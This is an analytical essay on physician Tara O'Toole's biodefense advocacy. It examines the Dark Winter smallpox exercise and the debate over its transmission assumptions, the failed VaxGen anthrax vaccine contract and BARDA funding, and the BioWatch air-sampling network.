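# Tara O'Toole on United States Biodefense and Its Gaps

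## Biological weapons as a strategic threat: the Dark Winter smallpox exercise

Tara O'Toole is an American physician who has argued for more than two decades for stronger biodefense, the measures that prevent, detect, respond to and recover from biological attacks and often natural epidemics. She practised medicine in Baltimore, took a master's degree in public health at Johns Hopkins University and worked for five years at the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science. From 1993 to 1997 she was assistant secretary of energy for environment, safety and health. She then helped found the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies, directed it from 2001 to 2003, and ran the Center for Biosecurity at the University of Pittsburgh for the next six years. In 2009 President Obama nominated her as under secretary for science and technology at the Department of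 Homeland Security. Most of these dates come from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' record of her hearing, *Nominations of Hon. Tara J. O'Toole and Jeffrey D. Zients* (2011). The Senate confirmed her in November 2009. She left in 2013 and went on to lead biotechnology work at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor for US security agencies.

Much of her case rests on the claim that biological weapons are strategic weapons. Strategic weapons, of which nuclear arms are the standard example, can cripple a state or decide a war, whereas tactical weapons help win battles.

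O'Toole ranks biological weapons with nuclear weapons on historical grounds. She has argued that the US offensive biological weapons program, which President Nixon ended in 1969, tested weapons with the area coverage and lethality of nuclear arms. The historical evidence is stronger for area coverage than for lethality. In 1957 and 1958, the Army Chemical Corps released fluorescent particles from an aircraft over the central United States, and samplers collected some of them more than a thousand miles away. In the 1960s, crews near Johnston Atoll in the Pacific sprayed live agents upwind of vessels carrying caged monkeys. These tests showed that one aircraft could spread an infectious cloud over a very large area. Nobody measured human deaths, so the comparison with nuclear lethality relies on calculations. The Office of Technology Assessment, O'Toole's former employer, published the best-known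 calculation in *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993). It estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax spores released over Washington on a clear, calm night might kill one to three million people, compared with roughly 0.6 to 1.9 million for a one-megaton hydrogen bomb. On a sunny day with a light breeze, the anthrax estimate fell below half a million.

Smallpox, unlike anthrax, spreads from person to person. The toll of an anthrax attack depends on the quantity released, the weather and the number of people downwind, but even a modest release of smallpox could do strategic damage if each victim infected enough others. O'Toole's best-known exercise, Dark Winter, was built around that possibility.

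### The exercise

On 22 and 23 June 2001, at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, a group of former senior officials played the National Security Council during a simulated smallpox attack. John Hamre of the Center for Strategic and International Studies proposed the exercise. O'Toole and her Hopkins colleague Thomas Inglesby designed it with Randall Larsen and Mark DeMier of ANSER, a research institute, according to *Dark Winter*, a page maintained by the organisers' successors at the Center for Health Security. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and James Woolsey played the director of central intelligence, a post he had once held. Frank Keating, then governor of Oklahoma, played himself. O'Toole played the deputy health secretary, who briefed the council on the epidemic.

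*Dark Winter* (2001), the exercise script from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, opens on 9 December 2002. The National Security Council has met to discuss Iraqi troops on the Kuwaiti border, but learns that Oklahoma City has 20 confirmed cases of smallpox, with 30 more suspected there and in Georgia and Pennsylvania. Investigators later trace the cases to releases at three shopping malls around 1 December. Smallpox kills about 30 percent of those who catch it and has no treatment, but vaccination within three or four days of exposure can save a patient. Routine vaccination in the United States had stopped in 1972, and *Dark Winter* estimates that 80 percent of the population is susceptible.

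The country had 12 million doses. The players could vaccinate only patients' contacts and essential workers, a method known as ring vaccination, which would leave 8.9 million doses after 2.5 million were reserved for the military. They could vaccinate everyone in the three affected cities, which would leave 6.1 million. Or they could vaccinate those cities and also send a share to every state, which would leave 1.4 million. Keating wanted to promise all 3.5 million Oklahomans a dose within 72 hours.

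By the second meeting, on 15 December, there were 2,000 cases and 300 deaths, and 1.25 million doses of vaccine remained. The governor of Texas closed the border with Oklahoma to anyone without proof of vaccination. A week later O'Toole reported 16,000 cases in 25 states and 1,000 deaths, 200 of them from the vaccine itself. The vaccine had run out, and new supplies were at least four weeks away. Her last chart projected three million cases and a million deaths by 6 February, with a note beside it that the numbers were "highly speculative." The game ended with anonymous letters demanding that American forces leave Saudi Arabia and the Persian Gulf.

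In *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002), O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby described the exercise for physicians and drew lessons from it. The organisers' findings were mostly about institutions. Federal, state and local governments were poorly connected to one another and to private companies. Hospitals and vaccine makers had no spare capacity, and containing a contagious weapon would raise unsettled legal and ethical problems. They also found that a biological attack could threaten vital national security interests. Washington paid little attention at first. After 11 September, Vice President Dick Cheney watched the videotapes and asked for a briefing, according to Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine.

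O'Toole's Pittsburgh center ran a sequel, Atlantic Storm, in 2005, this time with players as European and North American leaders. The US vaccine supply had grown in the four years since Dark Winter and could now cover the whole population. Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* reported that Italy and Sweden had enough for about a tenth of theirs. The players argued over who should share.

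### Ten infections per case

The projection of three million cases depends on the secondary transmission rate, the average number of people infected by each person infected in an attack. The designers of Dark Winter set it at 10. Milton Leitenberg, a senior research scholar at the University of Maryland, objected that this was three times the normal rate for smallpox. *New Homeland Security Science Chief Nominee Sparks Debate on Bioterror Threat* (Clark, 2009) reported his conclusion that this choice made the outbreak nearly impossible to contain and guaranteed a "disastrous outcome" whatever the players did.

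O'Toole answered him at her nomination hearing. She and her colleagues had started with the importations of smallpox into Europe in the 1960s, when travellers now and then carried the virus into countries that had almost got rid of it. They set aside the importations in which nobody else fell ill. They also set aside everything outside winter, because the virus survives longer in cool, dry air and "a thinking enemy" would choose that season. Six outbreaks remained. The secondary transmission rate in these, she told the senators, lay between 9.3 and 17.3 with 95 percent confidence, so 10 was a conservative choice. (She also placed the fictional attack in June 2001, the month of the exercise. The script has it in December, which suits her argument about winter rather better.)

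A confidence interval from six outbreaks describes only the uncertainty about outbreaks of that kind. It does not cover the importations that the designers excluded, which are the ones in which smallpox spread least. Excluding some of them was reasonable, because European doctors in the 1960s recognised smallpox and isolated patients quickly, while most American doctors in 2001 had never seen a case. But an unrecognised patient can also infect few people or nobody, by chance or through having few contacts, and a planner who wants an average has to count such patients too.

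Her critics relied on figures with the opposite fault. In *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*, Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001) described a model built at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It assumed that each patient infected three others, a rate they called notably higher than most historical averages. In an appendix, they listed outbreaks in which investigators had recorded who infected whom, and most averaged fewer than two infections per patient. A Fox News commentary used this material to ask whether Dark Winter was "critically flawed."

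Many of those averages are poor measures of how contagious smallpox is, though. Any outbreak that begins with one person and then dies out has an average below one, however contagious the virus. In the 1970 hospital outbreak at Meschede, Germany, 20 people fell ill, including the traveller who started it. The 20 patients passed on 19 infections, an average of 0.95, even though one of them infected 17 others. Meltzer and colleagues noted that the averages were low partly because every outbreak had ended. Their best figure for early spread comes from six outbreaks in which the first patients infected an average of 1.48 people. Many of the people around those patients had been vaccinated or had survived smallpox, so this figure is also too low for a population with little immunity.

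The second half of O'Toole's defence was a 2001 paper in *Nature* by Raymond Gani and Steve Leach of Porton Down, the British defence research site. She described it as putting the rate somewhere between 4 and 12. The paper appeared six months after the exercise, so it could support the choice of 10 but could not have guided it. CIDRAP News' *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* (2001) reported that Gani and Leach estimated a rate of 4 to 6 for infections caught in the community in a modern industrial country. The rate might "transiently" reach 10 to 12 before doctors recognised the disease and hospitals controlled it. Gani and Leach also wrote that estimates of 10 to 20 came from atypical outbreaks, and that those around 2 seemed to neglect existing immunity.

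That criticism applies to both camps and looks about right. If 4 to 6 is the correct figure for ordinary spread, choosing winter outbreaks that spread widely roughly doubled the estimate. Leitenberg's "tripled" assumes a baseline of about 3, which is low for a population with so little immunity.

The word "transiently" is a bigger problem for Dark Winter than the size of the number. In the script, doctors recognise smallpox eight days after the attack, but the average incubation period is two weeks and patients become contagious when the rash appears. Most of the people infected in the malls would therefore have begun to infect others after the whole country knew about the outbreak. A high rate for this first round of spread is still defensible, since hospitals had few isolation rooms and smallpox had spread best in hospitals in Europe. In O'Toole's chart, however, the total grows tenfold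 again in January and again in February, even though schools were closed nationwide, travel was restricted and shopping malls were nearly deserted.

Yugoslavia's 1972 outbreak is the useful comparison because it most resembles the designers' assumptions. Eleven early patients infected 140 people, about 13 each, and those 140 infected 23. By then the government had imposed quarantine and begun vaccinating the entire country. Dark Winter's president lacked the vaccine for a national campaign, so transmission in the scenario could not be expected to fall as steeply, though some fall seems very likely.

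### What the rate changes

At the hearing, O'Toole also claimed that the rate, "one way or another," does not change the scenario. Senator Joseph Lieberman, the committee's chairman, had already said that the matter looked to him like an academic debate.

The claim is wrong about the case counts. If an attack infects 100 people and nothing slows the spread, the number of new cases in each generation is the number in the previous one multiplied by the transmission rate. A rate of 5 is the middle of Gani and Leach's range for spread in the community.

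| New cases | Rate of 3 | Rate of 5 | Rate of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected in the attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First generation | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Second generation | 900 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Third generation | 2,700 | 12,500 | 100,000 |

The same arithmetic applies to O'Toole's chart, which starts with 3,000 people infected in the attack and reaches three million after three more generations. If each person infected three others, the total would be 120,000 cases and, with the chart's death rate of one in three, about 40,000 deaths instead of a million. This would still be a disaster for a country that had not had a case of smallpox since 1949. Meltzer and colleagues called the assumed transmission rate the most important variable in their model, in which doubling it raised the cumulative cases after a year more than a hundredfold.

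The rate also determines how hard an outbreak is to stop. An epidemic shrinks once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. Isolation and vaccination together therefore have to prevent two in every three infections at a rate of 3, and nine in ten at a rate of 10. In the CDC model, which began with 100 infected people and a rate of 3, health workers could end the outbreak by isolating a quarter of the patients with visible symptoms each day, if vaccination also cut transmission by a third. Ending it took a year, and about 4,200 people fell ill. Leitenberg's complaint that the designers had made containment nearly impossible is therefore reasonable, although smallpox spread slowly, with two to three weeks between generations of cases according to the National Academies, which gives a government time even at a high rate.

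Her claim holds up much better when applied to the lessons. By 15 December the players had nearly exhausted the vaccine, but all 2,000 patients had caught smallpox in the original attack, and the second generation of cases was not due until about the 20th. The shortage came from the size of the attack, the limit of 12 million doses and the politics of distributing them. The three affected metropolitan areas alone had 11.3 million residents. Keating had demanded doses even earlier, at the first meeting, and Texas and Oklahoma quarreled at the second. A designer could have set the transmission rate at 3 and left those two meetings almost unchanged. Only the third meeting, with its collapsing cities and a chart showing figures in the millions, depended on a rate near 10.

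Scientific American called Dark Winter the gravest of the outbreak scenarios when it reported on the government's later plan to offer smallpox vaccine to 10.5 million Americans in phases. The plan rested partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models, and some scientists saw little data to support vaccination on that scale. Smallpox vaccine harms some recipients. Dark Winter estimated that as many as one in 5,000 might suffer a serious, possibly lethal complication, or about 2,100 of the 10.5 million. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how likely an attack is and how far the disease would spread, so the transmission rate mattered to the decision.

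O'Toole told the committee that she really had one "very persistent" critic on this question. Leitenberg was her most persistent critic, but the commentary and the reporting on the vaccination plan show that she had others.

### Who could carry out such an attack

Leitenberg had a broader objection that would hold even if O'Toole had the transmission rate right. In a 2005 study for the Army War College, he concluded that the threat of a biological attack was insignificant because terrorists lacked the skill to produce or handle the weapons. He added that exaggerating the threat could create danger, since officials who keep announcing how devastating such weapons would be may persuade someone to learn the necessary skills or recruit people who have them.

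Larsen defended the exercises he had helped design, telling Clark that they were meant to force authorities to develop a strategy. He agreed that Al Qaeda's members might not be able to make a biological weapon but said this was the wrong worry: "We're worried about a biologist becoming a terrorist." He also argued that Leitenberg could not see the relevant evidence because he lacked a security clearance. Leitenberg answered that some of his information came directly from US intelligence sources. Outsiders cannot check either man's claim about the evidence, so this part of the dispute should probably count for little.

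On smallpox, the two sides were closer than they sounded. Two years before Dark Winter, O'Toole (1999) wrote in *Smallpox* that only a terrorist with the resources of a rogue state behind him could obtain and use the virus. The exercise was consistent with this view. Players read in one memo that the chance of a domestic group having done this without a state sponsor was "virtually zero," and that making a smallpox weapon was beyond any known terrorist organisation. Leitenberg's point about unskilled terrorists therefore mostly does not apply to Dark Winter, because its attacker was a state or a state's client. Larsen's biologist does not fit the scenario either, because only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially held the virus, and a biologist would have needed access to one of those stocks or to a secret one.

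The biologist fits anthrax much better, since it occurs in nature and many laboratories kept it. According to the same memo, a well-funded and technically sophisticated domestic group could make an anthrax weapon. Three months after the exercise, somebody mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army biodefense laboratory, who had died before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, Larsen had described the attacker correctly, and so had critics such as the Rutgers microbiologist Richard Ebright, who warned that letting more people work with these agents would increase the number able to misuse them.

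## Vaccines and medicines: the BioShield anthrax contract

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the federal government wanted a vaccine it could give quickly to millions of civilians. The only licensed one, BioThrax, dated from 1970 and required six injections over 18 months, followed by yearly boosters. To replace it, the government awarded the first and largest contract under Project BioShield, the 2004 program that buys medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests) against biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threats. The contract failed, and O'Toole made it her main example of what was wrong with how the country prepared.

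### How BioShield buys a medicine

Congress gave BioShield $5.6 billion to spend over ten years. Before a purchase, the Department of Homeland Security assesses whether an agent, such as the anthrax bacterium, poses a "material threat" to national security. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then decides which countermeasures and how many doses to seek, and invites companies to bid. Under the original law, both secretaries had to recommend each purchase and the president had to approve it. The winning company delivers to the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency medicines, vaccines and supplies.

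HHS can sign a contract up to eight years before it expects the product to have a licence. It promises to buy a set quantity at a set price, and under the 2004 rules it paid only on delivery. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, explained in *Project Bioshield* (2007) that the promise removes the risk that nobody will buy a finished product, but the company still bears the risk that it will never finish one.

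Even a guaranteed sale is not very attractive when the government is the only customer, because the company has nowhere else to sell if HHS changes its requirements or buys a rival product. In *Six Years After Anthrax*, her written testimony to the Senate homeland security committee, O'Toole (2007) pointed to the factory as a further cost. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses a vaccine together with the plant that makes it, and stockpiled doses expire, so somebody has to keep a whole plant running to fill occasional replacement orders. Large drug companies mostly stayed away, which left BioShield dependent on small biotechnology firms that had never brought a product to market.

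### The VaxGen contract

VaxGen, one of these firms, was developing a vaccine from a single purified anthrax protein, recombinant protective antigen (rPA). The vaccine was supposed to work in three doses or fewer. On 4 November 2004, HHS agreed to buy 75 million doses for $877.5 million, or $11.70 a dose, with the first 25 million due within two years.

At that point VaxGen was at least a year away from finishing the trials to determine the dose, and it had not completed the stability tests under its first research contract with the National Institutes of Health (NIH). One HHS official put the chance of success at 80 to 90 percent. A key VaxGen official told GAO that the company had estimated 10 to 15 percent. Industry experts thought that a vaccine at this stage typically had a 30 percent chance and needed another five to eight years.

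VaxGen never had more than 120 employees, and its chief scientific officer left during the trials. The requirements also changed seven months after the award, when the FDA issued draft guidance on the emergency use of unlicensed products. NIH officials had assumed that a BioShield product needed to be about 30 percent of the way to a licence, but they interpreted the guidance as requiring 85 to 90 percent. HHS had bought 10 million doses of BioThrax as a stopgap, and the FDA told VaxGen that doctors would use the new vaccine only when BioThrax had run out. In November 2006 the FDA blocked the next trial because it doubted that the vaccine would remain stable. HHS canceled the contract on 19 December, the day President Bush signed a law meant to revive BioShield, as CIDRAP's *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006) reported.

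O'Toole's account of these events, given ten months later, is broadly accurate but imprecise about dates. After mentioning the award, she said the cancellation came "four years later", but the contract lasted 25 months. Four years is the time from 2002, when HHS first set its requirement, to the cancellation. She also said that delivery had been due in 2008, but that was the revised schedule, which HHS granted in May 2006 when VaxGen was already late.

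O'Toole said HHS ordered 18.75 million more doses of BioThrax nine months after the cancellation. GAO put the new purchase at 10 million doses. Her figure is probably the better one, because GAO finished its review in August and she was describing a September order. She told the senators that the vaccine in stock would cover about three million people, which fits GAO's count of 10 million doses if each person gets three, the usual course after exposure. The new order would cover about six million more, leaving the total far short of the 25 million people that 75 million doses were meant to protect.

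She added that three million was "not enough to immunize a single, small city." In 2007, New York and Los Angeles were the only U.S. cities with more than three million residents.

HHS also had a reasonable answer on anthrax. Gerald Parker, its witness at the hearing, said that the stockpile held 60-day courses of antibiotics for over 40 million people (transcript, Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Six Years After Anthrax*, 2008). He called antibiotics the first line of defence but also wanted vaccine to give with them. The antibiotics make the vaccine shortage less alarming than O'Toole suggested, provided that the strain is not resistant and the pills arrive in time. Homeland Security had already listed multi-drug-resistant anthrax as a separate threat, and O'Toole doubted that more than a handful of cities or states could distribute the stockpile quickly.

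### Her diagnosis

O'Toole thought BioShield's first problem was money. HHS was trying to cover all 14 threats that Homeland Security had identified (GAO counted 13) from one fund of $5.6 billion, or $400 million per threat. The usual estimate at the time for developing a single drug was $800 million. Her written text has "$800 billion," evidently a slip, since her argument makes sense only in millions and the FDA's range for a vaccine was $500 million to $1.2 billion. At the hearing she compared the approach to "basically shopping at Costco," saying that HHS had stopped asking what the country needed and was asking what it could get for the money.

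The comparison is fair as a rough guide. The $800 million is a 2003 estimate by Joseph DiMasi and fellow economists of what companies spent per approved drug, including spending on drugs that failed. However, about half of it was the return that investors gave up by tying up their money for years, so the cash cost was close to $400 million, about the same as BioShield's share for each threat. NIH also paid for much of the early research, and one antibiotic can work against several bacteria. But a company will not take part unless it expects a return, and $400 million would have left nothing for making the doses. The VaxGen contract alone committed 16 percent of the fund.

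Her second complaint was that an average of 27 months passed between a threat determination and a BioShield award, longer than a small company living on investors' money could wait. This delay may well have driven firms away, but it does not explain why VaxGen's contract failed. HHS asked for bids in March 2004 and signed in November, which NIH officials told GAO was too early. According to GAO, the contract failed because HHS rushed to buy an immature product on an impossible schedule before anyone had settled the requirements. If BioShield had moved faster without changing how it awarded contracts, it would probably have signed more like this one.

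O'Toole was more persuasive about the fear of failure. Of 5,000 promising compounds, she said, five reach clinical trials and one wins approval, so a program that expects every project to succeed will avoid anything difficult. She thought the VaxGen affair had made HHS even more cautious. GAO's findings suggest that backing more than one developer would help. GAO praised NIH for backing two anthrax vaccine developers in case one failed, but HHS then placed its entire order with one of them.

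The 2006 law created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to fund countermeasures through the stage that VaxGen had skipped, between early research and purchase, when trials are expensive and small companies often go bankrupt. The law also let HHS pay up to half of a BioShield contract as the company met milestones. Congress authorised $1.07 billion for BARDA for fiscal years 2006 to 2008, but an authorisation only permits spending, and by October 2007 Congress had appropriated $99 million. O'Toole gave this figure in her written testimony but then told the senators that BARDA had received nothing. For 2008 the House proposed $135.5 million and the Senate $159 million, both below the president's request of $189 million. O'Toole wrote that companies took these sums as evidence that Congress was not serious, and she asked whether they were wrong.

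Part of the shortfall arose because fiscal year 2006 had ended before BARDA existed. Even so, the higher of the two proposals would have brought the three-year total to only about a quarter of the authorised sum. The department O'Toole was criticising agreed with her on this point. Parker told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the lack of a strong advanced development program had placed too much risk on BioShield's projects.

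### From stockpiles to vaccines on demand

A stockpile keeps costing money after the government has filled it. GAO found that BioThrax worth about $123 million would expire in 2008 and another $106 million worth in 2009, and recommended passing older doses to the military, which vaccinated troops routinely. Parker agreed to work on that but objected to the word "waste," saying that throwing away expired medicine is part of the cost of being prepared.

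By 2019 O'Toole had largely lost faith in this approach. In *Hearing on Biothreats*, O'Toole (2019) told a Senate armed services subcommittee that slow drug development and "expensive (and inevitably inadequate) stockpiles" would not be enough. She wanted the country to develop technologies for designing and making tests, vaccines and treatments fast enough to affect an epidemic already under way. In her 2007 testimony she had already called "broad spectrum" drugs, which work against several agents, a rational response to a growing list of threats, but warned that they usually took ten years or more to develop.

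The COVID-19 pandemic tested the idea within weeks. Chinese scientists released the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and two days later NIH and the company Moderna had settled on a vaccine design. The vaccine used messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs the body's cells to make a viral protein. Developers can target a new virus by changing the mRNA sequence. The first volunteer received a dose in March. In December, eleven months after the genome's release, the FDA authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's mRNA vaccine and then Moderna's.

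This shows she was right about design and about much of the manufacturing. Eleven months is less than half the 27 months HHS had once needed to award a contract. Nearly 300,000 Americans had died by then, but far more died afterwards, so the vaccines arrived in time to affect the epidemic. They had advantages that an anthrax vaccine lacks. Years of research on related coronaviruses had shown which protein to target and how to hold it in shape. The government backed several candidates at once and paid for production before the trials were over. Pfizer accepted a promise of payment on delivery, much as VaxGen had, but it was a giant company that could sell its vaccine worldwide.

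Eleven months would be much too slow for the two attacks O'Toole had warned about most. Most victims of an anthrax release would fall ill within days or weeks. In Dark Winter, smallpox went from the first cases to a projected three million in about two months. Only medicine already stockpiled, such as the smallpox vaccine the country stocked after 2001, could help many of those people. Vaccines on demand suit a new or engineered virus for which nobody could have stocked anything, but for known agents they look like a supplement to the stockpile.

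### Money and law in 2026

In August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ended nearly $500 million of federal funding for mRNA vaccine research, much of it for respiratory viruses. He argued that these vaccines protect poorly against such infections. Madad's *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake* called the decision a dangerous reversal of scientific progress. The projects belonged to BARDA, the agency O'Toole had wanted Congress to fund. It lost much of its work on the technology closest to what she had called for in 2019. The technology has kept advancing. CIDRAP's *First mRNA flu shot gets FDA approval* reported the first licence for an mRNA influenza vaccine.

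BARDA is funding broad-spectrum drugs instead of relying on one medicine per virus. *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026), from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), described a competition, now worth $150 million, for antivirals that work across a viral family. ASPR, the part of HHS that runs BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile, gave nine teams $2.5 million each in August to work on the families that include dengue, Zika and chikungunya. These projects are at an early stage, and O'Toole's estimate of ten years or more may still apply.

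BARDA was neglected in 2007, but it no longer is. By March 2026 the FDA had granted 110 approvals, licences and clearances to products BARDA supported. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* shows annual funding well above anything Congress considered in 2007, and proposed cuts for the coming year.

| Millions of dollars | 2025 final | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 |
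| Project BioShield | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 938 |

About $105 million of BARDA's cut is staff costs moved to another budget line, so the real reduction is roughly $290 million.

ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) estimated that countermeasures across four health agencies would cost $66.9 billion for fiscal years 2025 to 2029. Holding spending at the level the president proposed for 2026 would fall $33.5 billion short. For 2027 alone, ASPR estimated that BARDA, BioShield and pandemic influenza would together need $13.7 billion, about eight times what the president requested for them. ASPR also acknowledged that appropriations "have never been sufficient" to meet every requirement, which is more or less what O'Toole told the Senate in 2007.

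These figures deserve some caution because the agencies that would spend the money produced them without weighing other uses for it. Congress also gave BARDA and the stockpile about $675 million more for 2026 than the president had proposed, which would narrow the gap by some $2 billion over three years if it continued. In CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations criticized the budget for lacking a cohesive plan of action. But the old problem of the single buyer remains. ASPR warned that the stockpile cannot afford everything BARDA has developed, and that products with no commercial market "may be lost."

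The law behind these programs has also partly lapsed. Congress renewed the 2006 act in 2013 and 2019, but many of its provisions expired in September 2023. Several were temporarily extended until September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025). On 24 November 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced a bill to renew the act. Trahan's office said in *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026) that the lapse had created uncertainty for health agencies and for the companies that make countermeasures.

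### Laboratories, influenza and the Alliance for Biosecurity

Some of O'Toole's critics thought that spending more on countermeasures could do harm. Richard Ebright warned that every additional laboratory handling dangerous agents added to the risk of misuse and accidents. The FBI blamed the anthrax letters on Bruce Ivins, a co-inventor of the rPA vaccine that VaxGen was developing. If the FBI was right, the attack that led to BioShield came from someone inside the research program that supplied BioShield's first product.

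Countermeasure research still needs these laboratories. Infecting volunteers with anthrax would be unethical, so the FDA requires evidence from animals instead, and researchers have to expose those animals to the live agent. Ebright's argument is strongest against adding laboratories and staff beyond what this testing needs, and it also justifies strict controls on the laboratories that remain.

Milton Leitenberg, O'Toole's main opponent over Dark Winter, objected that biodefense took money from pandemic influenza, a danger certain to recur. The figures from 2007 partly support him. HHS had awarded over $3 billion for pandemic preparedness since December 2005, while BioShield had used about $2 billion of its fund since 2004, so BioShield was not depriving influenza work of money by then. But the total for civilian biodefense as a whole was much larger, about $40 billion since 2001 by O'Toole's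 own estimate. Official priorities have since moved closer to Leitenberg's. In ASPR's 2026 estimate, pandemic influenza is the largest investment against any single threat.

The last complaint concerned O'Toole's own interests. In September 2009, while her nomination was before the Senate, the Washington Times reported that her government ethics filing omitted her role in the Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry-funded group that lobbied for biodefense spending. The Department of Homeland Security replied that she did not have to list the role, because the Alliance was not incorporated.

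That answer was narrow, but she had hardly hidden the connection. In her 2007 testimony O'Toole told the same committee that her center had helped organise the Alliance and took part in it. But she described it as a partnership between government and industry, and a senator might not have gathered from this that its members stood to gain from the spending she recommended. Its later members included Emergent BioSolutions, the maker of BioThrax, according to the Alliance for Biosecurity's *Joins Over 115 Organizations in Calling for Bipartisan Reauthorization*. For 2027 the Alliance has asked Congress to give BARDA $1.4 billion, more than twice the president's request. HHS reached the same view as O'Toole of why BioShield needed BARDA, so her case for it does not depend on her impartiality. Her estimates of how much money would be enough deserve more suspicion, as do ASPR's.

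## Detecting and managing an epidemic: BioWatch and divided federal responsibility

Medicines help after a covert attack only if someone detects the attack in time to distribute them. In 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began deploying BioWatch, a network of air samplers, to give early warning of an airborne release. In 2007, O'Toole told the Senate that she doubted BioWatch was worth expanding. She thought the government had focused on detecting the start of an epidemic and neglected what leaders would need to know once it was under way.

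### From air filter to public health decision

BioWatch samplers stand in outdoor public spaces in about 35 metropolitan areas. Each draws air through a filter. A worker has to collect the filter by hand at least once every 24 hours and take it to a public health laboratory. Technicians there test it for five biological agents, according to *Surveying the Threat of Agroterrorism* (George, 2025). Asha George was then executive director of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former officials. GAO put the time from release to result at 12 to 36 hours. Much of the range comes from the sampling period, since traces of a cloud that passes just after a filter change stay in the sampler for a day.

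A positive result means the filter holds genetic material from one of the agents. Officials still do not know whether the organism is alive or whether anyone released it on purpose. Federal, state and local officials confer, take more samples and ask hospitals about unusual patients. Local health authorities then decide whether to hand out antibiotics.

GAO counted 149 positive results between 2003 and 2014, none from an attack. In September 2005, samplers on the National Mall in Washington detected the bacterium that causes tularemia during a weekend of large crowds. The CDC alerted doctors about six days later, and no cases turned up. Tularemia symptoms usually appear within three to five days of exposure, so in a real attack many victims would already have been ill before the alert.

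In 2007, O'Toole said that in several such incidents the detectors had correctly identified an organism, but health officials were reluctant to act as though an attack were under way until they had clinical cases. Their caution was reasonable, because some of these organisms live in American soil and wildlife, and treating a city unnecessarily would be costly. But if officials wait for patients, they lose the early warning that the samplers were supposed to provide.

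She also asked whether alert doctors would recognise a large attack just as quickly. They probably would not if only laboratory time is counted, because most people who inhale anthrax take several days to fall ill and a BioWatch result within 36 hours would usually come first. George went further and said that hospital admissions would reveal an attack long before BioWatch "definitively reported" it. That seems too strong if he meant only the laboratory result, but plausible if "definitively" includes the time officials spend looking for confirmation.

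Her last major doubt was that attackers could learn which places had samplers and go elsewhere. O'Toole cited a 2003 estimate by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, that covering the whole country would cost $40 per person a year, or $12 billion for 300 million people. BioWatch now costs a little over $80 million a year, so full coverage would cost roughly 150 times as much, even before inflation. That cost rules out covering the whole country, but covering some places could still help, because an attacker who has to leave New York for a smaller city will reach fewer people. However, the attacker could also stay in New York and release the agent indoors, or use one that the laboratories do not test for.

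### The case for BioWatch

The best argument for BioWatch is that antibiotics prevent inhaled anthrax much better than they cure it. Five of the 11 people who developed it in 2001 died despite hospital treatment. If an attack exposed hundreds of thousands of people, starting antibiotics a day earlier could save many of them. The pattern of positive filters would also give officials a rough idea of where the cloud had gone and who needed medicine first, which they could not learn from a doctor with one sick patient.

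DHS has kept making this case despite repeated failures to improve the system. Defense Daily's *Despite Canceling Next-Generation Bio-Detection System, DHS Examining Upgrades, Advances To BioWatch* reported that officials considered the threat real and remained committed to the existing network. Al Mauroni, who writes on weapons of mass destruction, argued in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* (2026) that BioWatch survived because nobody wanted to be blamed for closing a project that might one day have detected a real attack. He also blamed Congress for refusing to pay for improvements, and thought it ridiculous to judge the whole country's preparedness by its air samplers.

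### What she would have funded instead

O'Toole preferred point-of-care tests, which give a result where the patient is, without a central laboratory. In 2007 doctors had no approved test of this kind for anthrax or any other likely bioterror agent. Such tests would work in towns without samplers. They would also distinguish infected people from those who were merely frightened, which matters when medicine is short.

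Her second preference was for electronic links between hospitals and health departments, which few health agencies had at the time. The links were meant to provide situational awareness, which O'Toole (2006), in *Roundtable on Public Health Preparedness in the 21st Century*, defined as an accurate, real-time understanding of what is happening and which interventions are feasible. Officials need to know how many people are sick, where they are, and how many beds and ventilators remain. O'Toole proposed making the links a condition of any federal grant related to homeland security, with non-electronic backups because communications had failed during Hurricane Katrina.

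O'Toole told the Senate in 2007 that links and electronic health records would be "far more cost-effective" than new generations of BioWatch. She gave no calculation, and electronic records cost far more than air samplers. Her argument depends on the benefit hospitals get from using their records every day, since a sampler produces nothing of value in a year without an attack.

Congress began paying hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records in 2009, and nearly all hospitals had them by 2020. Electronic links to health departments lagged badly, and some departments were still receiving COVID-19 results by fax. In September 2020, Medicare began requiring hospitals to report cases and bed capacity as a condition of taking part in the program. The requirement followed O'Toole's 2006 idea but carried a much larger penalty. It lapsed in spring 2024, and a narrower weekly version replaced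 it that November.

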